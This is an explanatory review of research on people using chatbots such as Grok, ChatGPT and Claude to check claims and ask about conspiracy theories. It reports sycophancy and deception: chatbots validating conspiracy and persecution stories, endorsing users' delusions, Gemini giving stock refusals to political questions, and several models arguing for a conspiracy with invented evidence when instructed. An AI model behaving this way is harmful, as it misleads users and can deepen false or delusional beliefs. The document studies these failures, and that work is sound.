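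Renault and colleagues counted only English requests, but their total may include interactions in every language. If it does, checks would make up about 15% of the English interactions, since English accounts for about half of Grok's use. The February figures imply a total of 22 million interactions, or roughly 100,000 a day. Mei and colleagues' autumn counts come to about 204,000 Grok replies a day in English and 314,000 in all languages. A total of 100,000 a day fits English alone better, but use was growing during 2025, so the total could also cover every language.

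The 7.6% is therefore best read as the share of requests that ask for a check in a recognisable phrase. The 17.8% is the share whose main purpose is a check, and the 21.7% is the share that involve one at all. The two larger figures are more useful for most questions about how people use Grok. At 21.7% of 204,000 daily replies, Grok would have answered about 44,000 checking requests a day in English in autumn 2025. *Who gets Grokked the most?* (Mantzarlis, 2026) similarly estimates that tens of thousands of X users ask for a check every day.

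### Sincere and rhetorical requests

Some people who type "is this true?" already know the answer and want to mock the post. The 24.4% of requests that Wack and Warren's model classed as rhetorical or empty overstates how common this is, because the model was instructed to put anything it couldn't classify into a category included in that figure. Those unclassifiable requests probably included many under deleted posts. In the main sample, which excludes missing posts, the rate was 13.6%.

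The better estimate is thus about one request in seven, but it is rough because nobody checked these labels by hand. A request labelled sincere may also come from someone who has already made up their mind. A niece who tags Grok under her uncle's moon-landing post may be certain that he is wrong, but a model given only his post and her "is this true?" would probably label her request sincere.

### What Grok answered

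Wack and Warren wanted to know how often people question accurate posts. They analyzed only the 29,294 opening posts that were still online and used a model to sort Grok's answers by verdict.

| Grok's verdict | Share of posts with an answer |
|---|---|
| True | 40.0% |
| False | 37.9% |
| Mixed | 20.0% |
| Declined to judge | 2.1% |

Of the 19,042 posts that Grok called either true or false, it called 51.4% true. Wack and Warren calculate that 39 professional fact-checking organisations rated only 8% of the claims they examined as true. Most of the difference is probably because fact-checkers choose claims that look wrong and important, while Grok answers whatever people send it.

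The 51.4% figure is based on the assumption that Grok's verdicts are correct. The researchers tested those verdicts by giving a sample of 600 requests to Perplexity's model. Excluding claims that Perplexity's model couldn't settle, it agreed with 84.2% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 79.8% of its "false" ones. By Perplexity's judgments, the share of claims that are true is 50.2% (95% interval 46.3% to 54.3%), counted by request rather than by post. The real uncertainty is larger than that interval because two models that rely on similar web pages can make the same mistakes.

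Wack and Warren interpret the result as people doubting accurate posts about as often as inaccurate ones. But a person can ask about a post without doubting it, for instance to be sure of welcome news before repeating it. The result also covers only opening posts that were still online months later, and false posts may be more likely to disappear.

Of the answered requests, 89.8% were about whether a stated claim was true, 5% about whether an image or video was authentic, and 4.6% about whether a quotation was genuine. The search phrases probably made the share for images too low, because people who suspect a picture tend to ask "is this real?" or "is this AI?", and the search included neither. The sample also ends on February 28, 2026, the day a US–Israeli coalition attacked Iran. In the war that followed, manipulated content had far greater volume and reach than in earlier conflicts, according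 to ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* (2026).

### How accurate the verdicts are

Renault and colleagues compared Grok's verdicts with those of professional fact-checkers, and their result changed between versions of the paper.

| | February 2026 version | September 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Posts that fact-checkers rated | 100 | 188 |
| Grok's agreement with a fact-checker | 54.5% | 57.9% |
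| Fact-checkers' agreement with one another | 64.0% | 59.3% |

The February version describes Grok as significantly worse than a second fact-checker. In the newest version, the gap is 1.4 percentage points, which is smaller than the margin of error of about seven points on Grok's figure alone, based on 188 posts. By this measure, Grok agrees with a professional fact-checker about as often as another professional does.

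This is limited reassurance, because the professionals agreed with one another on fewer than two thirds of the posts. They rated each post true, uncertain or false, so random guesses would have matched about a third of the time. Much of the disagreement probably involves the uncertain rating. In the February version, Grok and Perplexity gave the same rating to 52.6% of the posts that both had checked and opposite ratings to 13.6%. In the remaining third, at least one of them rated the post uncertain.

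Neither figure means that Grok is right 57.9% of the time, because the sample contains only posts that people had asked both bots about. Also, where the fact-checkers disagree, there is no agreed answer to compare Grok's with. The February version also reports that Grok did better when the researchers queried it through its programming interface than when it replied on X, possibly because they asked later, when more evidence was available.

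Grok seems to do worst on breaking news. After the Israel-Iran war began in June 2025, DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) examined about 130,000 posts and found inaccurate and conflicting verdicts. Mantzarlis lists later errors about the Bondi Beach attack and US strikes on Iran, but allows that Grok may be right more often than wrong overall. In *As Social Media Scales Back Fact-Checking, Can Technologies Fill the Gap?* (Glauser, 2026), the misinformation researcher Cameron Martel explains that a language model has no existing information about events that are still unfolding. Grok can search the web, but in the first hours the web may hold little beyond the rumour. Readers often can't judge the evidence themselves, because only 30.4% of the answers Wack and Warren studied named a source or gave a link, while another 59.8% referred to unnamed reports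 or searches.

The answers can nevertheless change what people believe. In the February version of their paper, Renault and colleagues report an experiment with 1,592 Americans in which reading a language model's fact-checks made participants' beliefs more accurate, by about as much as professional fact-checks do in other studies. Participants' responses depended on their party when they knew that a fact-check came from Grok, but not when they knew that it came from Perplexity.

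However, the experiment showed participants the fact-checks, while few people on X see a typical Grok reply. The most likely reader is the person who asked, who may have more reason than a participant to accept or resist the answer.

### Grok and Community Notes

X's other system for correcting posts is Community Notes, in which volunteers write notes and rate one another's. X displays a note under a post only when raters who usually disagree find it helpful. Of the 29,294 posts that Wack and Warren studied, 15.6% had at least one note written about them and 3.3% had one displayed. X displayed a note under 7.0% of the posts that Grok called false and 1.6% of those it called true.

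Bobek and colleagues found similarly little overlap in spring 2025. Among posts that people had asked Grok to verify, 10.0% received a note and 2.2% displayed one. Notes were even rarer on posts that prompted other kinds of request, and only 0.1% of those that prompted casual chat displayed one. Volunteers and Grok's users thus tend to choose the same kinds of post, but Grok answers questions about far more of them.

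Grok is also faster than Community Notes. In Bobek and colleagues' data, the median time from a post to a request to verify it was 6 hours, compared with 10 hours to the first note and 21 hours to the first displayed note. In 85.7% of the cases where X eventually displayed a note, someone had asked Grok before it appeared. Wack and Warren's figure is 94.3%, with a median gap of 7.3 hours between the first request and the first displayed note. Their sample somewhat exaggerates the gap because it includes only posts that someone asked Grok about, and people have much less reason to ask when a note appears early.

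Someone who doubts a true post on X can get public confirmation from Grok but not from Community Notes, because X displays only notes that call a post misleading. Volunteers wrote 2,981 notes saying that a questioned post was not misleading, and X displayed none of them. Raters marked these notes as helpful in 60.6% of ratings, against 50.0% for notes that called a post misleading.

Grok's verdicts sometimes contradict the notes. Among posts that displayed a note and that Grok had called true or false, Grok had called about 19% true. The first version of Renault and colleagues' paper gave a figure between 21% and 28% for Grok and Perplexity, according to Glauser. Not all of these cases are errors. Wack and Warren had a model read the 171 notes on the posts that Grok had called true, and in 37.4% of them the writer accepted the central claim but objected to the framing, a missing detail or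 something that had since changed.

Researchers disagree about whether Grok is replacing Community Notes. Bobek and colleagues call the systems complementary, because the number of requests to Grok about a post didn't predict whether the post would display a note. But they compared posts, so they would not have detected volunteers who had stopped writing notes altogether. Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou looked for such a decline, according to Indicator, by projecting the trend from the three months before Grok's launch. Note requests, contributors, new notes and ratings all fell below that trend in the three months after. Renault and colleagues also found a substantial fall in new notes, but don't claim that Grok caused it.

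Wack and Warren count about 1,046,000 notes written by volunteers in 2024 and 810,000 in 2025, a fall of 23%. They count 877,000 notes in the first nine months of 2026, but X has let AI programs write notes since September 2025, and by January 2026 these programs were writing about 18% of the notes rated helpful. They may account for much of the recovery, so the totals don't show that the volunteers came back.

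### Checking in private chats

In a private chat, the user has to state or paste the claim because there is no post that contains it. The message often looks like any other question, so researchers can't find checks by searching for a phrase. "Did NASA fake the moon landing?" could come from someone testing what an uncle said or from a student who has just read that some people believe it. It is a check only if the user met the claim somewhere and wants it tested, which the message may not mention.

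This is one reason why the lists of uses from OpenAI, Anthropic and Shelby and colleagues have no category for checking claims. Mei and colleagues believe that people check claims much less often in private chats than on X, but they cite a 2024 Anthropic study that couldn't easily show this. Checks on vaccines, elections and football transfers would probably have gone into that study's groups about health, politics and sport.

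*What do people want to fact-check?* (2026) reports that about one in four requests to tools used specifically for fact-checking concerns a statement that evidence can't settle, such as a moral judgment, a prediction or a matter of taste. People have no reason to be stricter about what they ask a general-purpose chatbot to check, so its answers to requests about such statements may present an opinion as fact.

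Since February 2026, reporters at Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, have asked Grok, ChatGPT and several Gemini models a neutrally worded question about each claim they check, just before publishing their own article on it. They found multiple errors, including AI-generated political banners identified as real and a fake council poster identified as official. Full Fact chose these claims because they seemed worth investigating, often during breaking news, so the error rate would overstate how often chatbots fail on everyday questions. But users may word their questions less neutrally than Full Fact does, which could lead to more errors.

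People sent ChatGPT about 2.5 billion private messages a day in mid-2025. If only one in 57,000 of them asked whether a claim was true, that would equal the 44,000 such requests a day that Grok answered in English on X that autumn.

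## Conspiracy theories and speculative questions

Some of the claims that people ask chatbots to check are conspiracy theories. *Just Asking Questions* (FitzGerald, Riedlinger and colleagues, 2026) uses the most common definition of a conspiracy theory, an attempt to explain an event or practice by the secret machinations of powerful people. Taken literally, this includes some true explanations, because powerful people do sometimes plot in secret. The paper's preprint (FitzGerald, Riedlinger and colleagues, 2025) therefore separates conspiracies such as Watergate, which documents and testimony confirm, from conspiracy theories, which lack that kind of evidence. Anyone who labels prompts this way has to judge the evidence for a claim as well as read the prompt.

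Studies have no shared definition of speculative questions. These questions go beyond the available evidence but, unlike conspiracy theories, need not allege a plot. Examples include whether a chatbot is conscious, whether reality is what it seems, and whether the user has discovered a way to travel faster than light.

### The same words from different people

Someone who asks a chatbot whether NASA faked the moon landing might believe it did, doubt it, be a student, or want a funny answer. "Are you feeling conscious?", a question from the shared ChatGPT conversations that De Vynck and Merrill analysed, could be a joke, a point about the philosophy of mind, or a sign that the user thinks the chatbot is alive. A count by subject would include all of these people, so researchers would have to work out who is sincere before they could count believers.

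For requests on X, Wack and Warren told their model to judge a user's stance mainly by comparing the request with the post it replies to, because the stance isn't clear from "is this true?" alone. A private chat usually has no such post. FitzGerald and colleagues classified questions by what they assume, so "Who killed JFK?" was neutral and "Why did the CIA kill JFK?" was leading. But they classified "Where can I read more about people controlling the weather?" as neutral, although it assumes that people control the weather.

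The wording of coding instructions can affect the results even when people are asked directly what they believe. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) asked Americans online whether they found any conspiracy theory credible, then had a model decide whether each answer described one. The model accepted about 45% of the answers that reached this step in the first study and about 80% in the second, which used more inclusive instructions. The second sample also had more Republicans, who were more likely to describe a theory, but that can't explain most of the gap.

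### How common such questions are

No published study reports what share of chatbot use is about conspiracy theories or speculation. Several figures that could be mistaken for that share measure something else.

The most detailed evidence comes from Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*. They collected the chat histories of 19 people who reported psychological harm from using a chatbot, 391,562 messages in all, and found delusional thinking in 15.5% of the users' messages. They recruited through a survey and through the Human Line Project, a support group for people harmed by chatbots, and left out any history that showed no sign of delusion. The 15.5% is therefore the share of these users' messages that showed delusional thinking, not an estimate of how many people have such chats. Delusions are also different from conspiracy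 theories. For example, about half of the 19 had pseudoscientific theories of their own, and about half discussed whether the AI was sentient, but only three felt that someone was watching them.

By early 2026 the Human Line Project had documented almost 300 cases, according to *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026). This is a minimum because it counts only people who came to the group's attention.

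Company data come closer to showing how common these conversations are. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used Anthropic's Clio system to examine 1.5 million Claude conversations for "reality distortion potential", meaning that the conversation could leave the user with false beliefs about the world. Fewer than one in 1,000 were severe cases. These included conversations in which Claude validated elaborate stories of persecution, sometimes with the word "CONFIRMED". But the measure also covers false beliefs unrelated to conspiracies, such as those about an illness, and it leaves out every conversation in which Claude rebutted a theory. The number of people who ask about conspiracy theories could be many times higher.

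Suppose that two thirds of chatbot users believe some conspiracy theory, near the middle of the 45% to 80% range above, and that each of them raises it with a chatbot once a year. In the earlier example of 1,000 users who average 52 conversations every four weeks, about 670 of the 670,000 conversations a year, or 0.1%, would involve a conspiracy theory. If each believer raised it every four weeks, the share would be 1.3%. They would have to raise it about twice a week to reach the 10% of shared conversations that the Washington Post classed as abstract musing.

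The true share is therefore probably closer to 1% than to 10%, and may be below 1%, though people who don't believe a theory also ask about it, and a few believers may talk about little else. At ChatGPT's mid-2025 rate, even 0.1% of messages would be 2.5 million a day.

### What shared chats and public threads show

In one conversation from the Post's collection, a user began with broad questions about how technology companies collect data, and ChatGPT gave factual answers about Meta and Google. The user then typed "Alphabet Inc. In regards to monsters Inc and the global domination plan", linking Google's parent company to a 2001 Pixar film. ChatGPT answered enthusiastically, calling the film "a disclosure through allegory of the corporate New World Order". It said Alphabet was guilty of aiding crimes against humanity and suggested tribunals like those at Nuremberg.

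In a conversation about American car exports, ChatGPT supplied sales figures until the user asked about Ford's part in "the breakdown of America", then began accusing Ford of having destroyed the working class. Another user asked whether ChatGPT was "a psyop disguised as a tool", and its answer began with "Yes".

A reader can't tell what the user believed in any of these cases. The message about *Monsters, Inc.* could easily be a joke, and ChatGPT seems to play along in its reply. The reply could still do harm, because a user who meant the question seriously would have got the same text.

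The Post also found that nearly 17,500 of ChatGPT's replies started with "yes", "correct" or a variation, almost ten times as many as started with "no" or "wrong". De Vynck and Merrill present this as a sign of sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users and flatter them. The count is weaker evidence than the examples. ChatGPT conversations in ShareChat, which probably overlaps with the Post's collection, average 5.3 exchanges. At that rate, the Post's 47,000 conversations would contain about 250,000 replies, and more than nine in ten would have started with neither kind of answer. A "yes" can also mean "yes, I can shorten that", or can be the right answer. To show that ChatGPT agrees too readily, the Post would have needed to check how many of the 17,500 replies should have disagreed with the user.

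The shared conversations can't show how often ChatGPT endorses conspiracy theories, because the Post gives no count of the endorsements and people chose which conversations to share.

Moore and colleagues' logs include the dull parts of a person's history as well as the dramatic ones. The researchers found sycophancy in more than 70% of the chatbots' messages, but that figure includes messages that only summarise what the user said. It is more telling that the chatbots attached grand significance to the user or the user's ideas in 37.5% of messages. One user had the ordinary thought that an AI's inability to feel stillness might rule out sentience, and the chatbot called it a huge potential angle for research and philosophy.

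*The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026), a follow-up to that study, found that chatbots endorsed a delusion in 28.6% of their messages and users in 15.3% of theirs. A statistical model in which each side's delusional messages could make the other's more likely fitted the sequence of messages significantly better than one that left out the chatbot's influence on the user. But with about 390,000 messages, even a slight influence would have produced a clear difference in fit, so the test is better evidence that chatbots influence users than that the influence is large.

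On X, where many users treat Grok as an arbiter of truth, people can approach a conspiracy theory without stating it. In one thread collected by Migliarini and colleagues, a user asks about the side effects of thimerosal, a mercury-containing preservative used in some vaccines. Grok says that they are usually mild, but that some studies suggest thimerosal is more toxic in combination with methylmercury, another mercury compound. The user asks whether people have methylmercury in their bodies, and Grok says that they can, mainly from fish. The user then asks whether the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, whose data Grok had cited, is a reliable source.

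All three are reasonable questions, and a worried parent might ask them in the same order. Together they also form an argument that vaccines are dangerous and that officials can't be trusted to say so. A coder who labelled each request separately would classify all three as information-seeking and miss that argument.

### The chatbot audit of late 2024

To find out how chatbots respond to such questions, researchers can ask the questions themselves. FitzGerald and colleagues did this between October 30 and December 16, 2024, with seven chatbots that have since been replaced, so the results are now mainly of historical interest. They chose five old theories and four that were in the news:

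- **Old:** chemtrails, the assassination of John F. Kennedy, the September 11 attacks as an inside job, Barack Obama's birthplace, and the "Great Replacement" of white populations.
- **New:** that Democrats controlled Hurricane Milton, that Haitian immigrants were eating pets, that Donald Trump staged the attempt on his life, and that he rigged the 2024 election.

The researchers wrote between 5 and 15 questions about each theory in the voice of a "casually curious" person who might have seen a rumour or a politician's remark. They began a new chat for each theory and coded every answer for ten features, such as whether it countered the theory with facts or gave the theory and the evidence equal weight. They collected roughly 630 answers, or about 90 per chatbot.

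| Chatbot | Typical response |
|---|---|
| Perplexity | Countered the theory and pointed to reliable sources more consistently than any other |
| Microsoft Copilot | Often countered the theory but seldom pointed to reliable sources |
| ChatGPT 3.5 Turbo | Often pointed to reliable sources but countered the theory less |
| ChatGPT 4 Mini | Sometimes left the Kennedy case open, for example by mentioning the CIA before Lee Harvey Oswald |
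| Gemini 1.5 Flash | Gave a stock refusal to 36 questions, mostly political ones |
| Grok-2 Mini | Usually countered the theory but also gave it credence as one of two sides |
| Grok-2 Mini in "Fun Mode" | Joked, avoided taking a position and recommended sites that promote the theories |

The chatbots countered the theory slightly more often when the question was leading (78% of replies) than when it was neutral (73%). This is reassuring about people who ask leading questions, such as why NASA faked the moon landing, but the difference is small and the researchers asked only one question at a time.

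Answers varied more by theory. Kennedy's assassination drew the most non-committal replies, and the Great Replacement and the story about Haitian immigrants drew the most open disapproval. FitzGerald and colleagues infer that companies build their safeguards selectively, and above all to avoid looking racist. That is plausible, but they examined only the chatbots' answers. They acknowledge that the Kennedy case still has open questions, so less definite replies about it may be partly justified. The two coders also agreed least on disapproval, scoring 0.65 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement.

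### What newer models do when told to mislead

In the closest test of newer models, *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) instructed chatbots to argue for or against a conspiracy theory that a participant was unsure about, and allowed the chatbots to invent evidence. In the last of four experiments, 1,272 Americans each talked to one of four models. These are the results when the model was instructed to promote the theory.

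| Model | Tried to promote the theory | Claims that were false | Change in belief, on a 100-point scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 40.7% | +23.2 |
| Grok 4 | 94% | 82.1% | +20.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | 88.6% | +16.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 21.4% | 3.6% | −14.0 |

GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the theory despite its instructions, so people left those conversations believing it less. The other three models followed their instructions. Someone who asks a question in an ordinary chat gives no instruction to deceive them, and these models might well have corrected them. The experiment is better evidence of what could happen if a chatbot's operator wanted it to spread a theory.

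In an earlier experiment in the series, researchers told GPT-4o to argue only with accurate claims. The effect of promoting a theory fell from 11.9 points to about 4.6, while the effect of arguing against one barely changed. The remaining effect of promotion probably came from true facts chosen to mislead. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* gives a theoretical reason to expect this. In its simulations of a user who weighs evidence perfectly and a chatbot that tends to agree with the user, restricting the chatbot to true statements makes runaway belief less common but doesn't prevent it.

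### Talking people out of a theory

The best-known experiments had chatbots argue against theories that people already believed. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, ran two main experiments with 2,190 American believers, in these steps:

1. Participants described a conspiracy theory that they found convincing and the evidence for it.
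2. GPT-4 Turbo condensed the theory into one sentence, and participants rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. Only those at 50 or above counted as believers.
3. Some participants had a three-round conversation with the model, which had read their reasons and had instructions to change their minds. The others talked to it about an unrelated subject, such as whether cats or dogs make better pets.
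4. Participants rated the sentence again.

Average confidence in the conspiracy theories fell by about 20% in the treated groups, though far from everyone changed sides. In the first experiment, 27.4% of treated participants ended below the midpoint of the belief scale, compared with 2.4% of the others. The drop had not faded when the researchers contacted participants again two months later. A professional fact-checker rated 127 of 128 claims from a sample of the conversations as true and one as misleading.

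A couple of dozen participants (1.2%) had named a conspiracy that really happened, such as MK Ultra, the CIA's mind-control experiments. Their belief didn't fall significantly, which suggests that the model was not simply arguing people out of whatever they believed, though the group was small.

*Just the Facts* (November 2026) examined why the conversations work. In the first of its two studies, 1,290 believers talked to GPT-4 in one of eight versions of the experiment. In the second, 903 believers talked to GPT-5.2, received a single message from it, or discussed something unrelated.

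| Version | Average drop in belief, in points |
|---|---|
| **Study 1 (GPT-4)** | |
| Standard conversation | 10.9 |
| Model told to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| Replies about half as long | 13.8 |
| Presented as a debate | 11.9 |
| Participants warned that the AI would try to persuade them | 9.1 |
| Rated sentence leaves out the participant's evidence | 13.3 |
| Belief rated before participants gave their evidence in detail | 10.3 |
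| Model told to persuade without facts or reasoning | 3.8 |
| **Study 2 (GPT-5.2)** | |
| Standard conversation | 14.6 |
| One tailored message | 11.8 |
| Unrelated conversation | 1.4 |

Removing the facts was the only change that clearly weakened the effect. Without them, the model used analogies, stories and appeals to feeling instead. The other comparisons in the first study could reliably detect only differences of at least six or seven points, more than half of the standard effect, so they could easily have missed a change that weakened the effect by a third.

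The results most relevant to ordinary use are that the model was effective without instructions to persuade and that a single message had most of the effect of a conversation. Many real exchanges about a theory are probably one question and one answer. But even the version told only to inform was also instructed to give counterarguments, and it had the participant's own reasons to respond to. The uncle's chatbot would have neither those instructions nor his reasons unless he provided them.

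### Believers who come unprompted

An experiment like this creates conversations that might not otherwise have happened. Participants were paid, and few dropped out once they learned that the subject was conspiracy theories. Costello, Pennycook and Rand wrote in 2024 that many entrenched believers are unlikely to choose to talk to a chatbot. Those who do can also choose what to ask. Someone who believes in chemtrails may ask which chemicals they contain, or ask for a leaflet to hand to neighbours, without inviting an argument about whether chemtrails exist.

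At home, believers can also close the app, rephrase the question or try another chatbot, whereas participants in the experiments had to finish the conversation to complete the study. Believers may prefer a chatbot that agrees with them. Sharma and colleagues found that users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations in which Claude risked distorting their beliefs or judgement. In Costello, Pelrine and colleagues' first two experiments, participants also rated the chatbot that promoted the theory as more informative and less adversarial than the one that argued against it.

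In the audit, researchers posed as a curious person, and no believers took part. It shows how the chatbots of 2024 would answer a first question, but not how a user would interpret the answer. It would also have missed what happened in the *Monsters, Inc.* and Ford conversations, where ChatGPT answered soberly at first and changed its tone once the user hinted at a point of view. In Moore and colleagues' logs, half of the conversations had 14 messages or more, and the average was 82.

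Those logs do follow people who started using a chatbot on their own and kept using it, but only people who were harmed. Someone whose chatbot talked them out of a theory over the same 82 messages would have had no reason to contact a support group.
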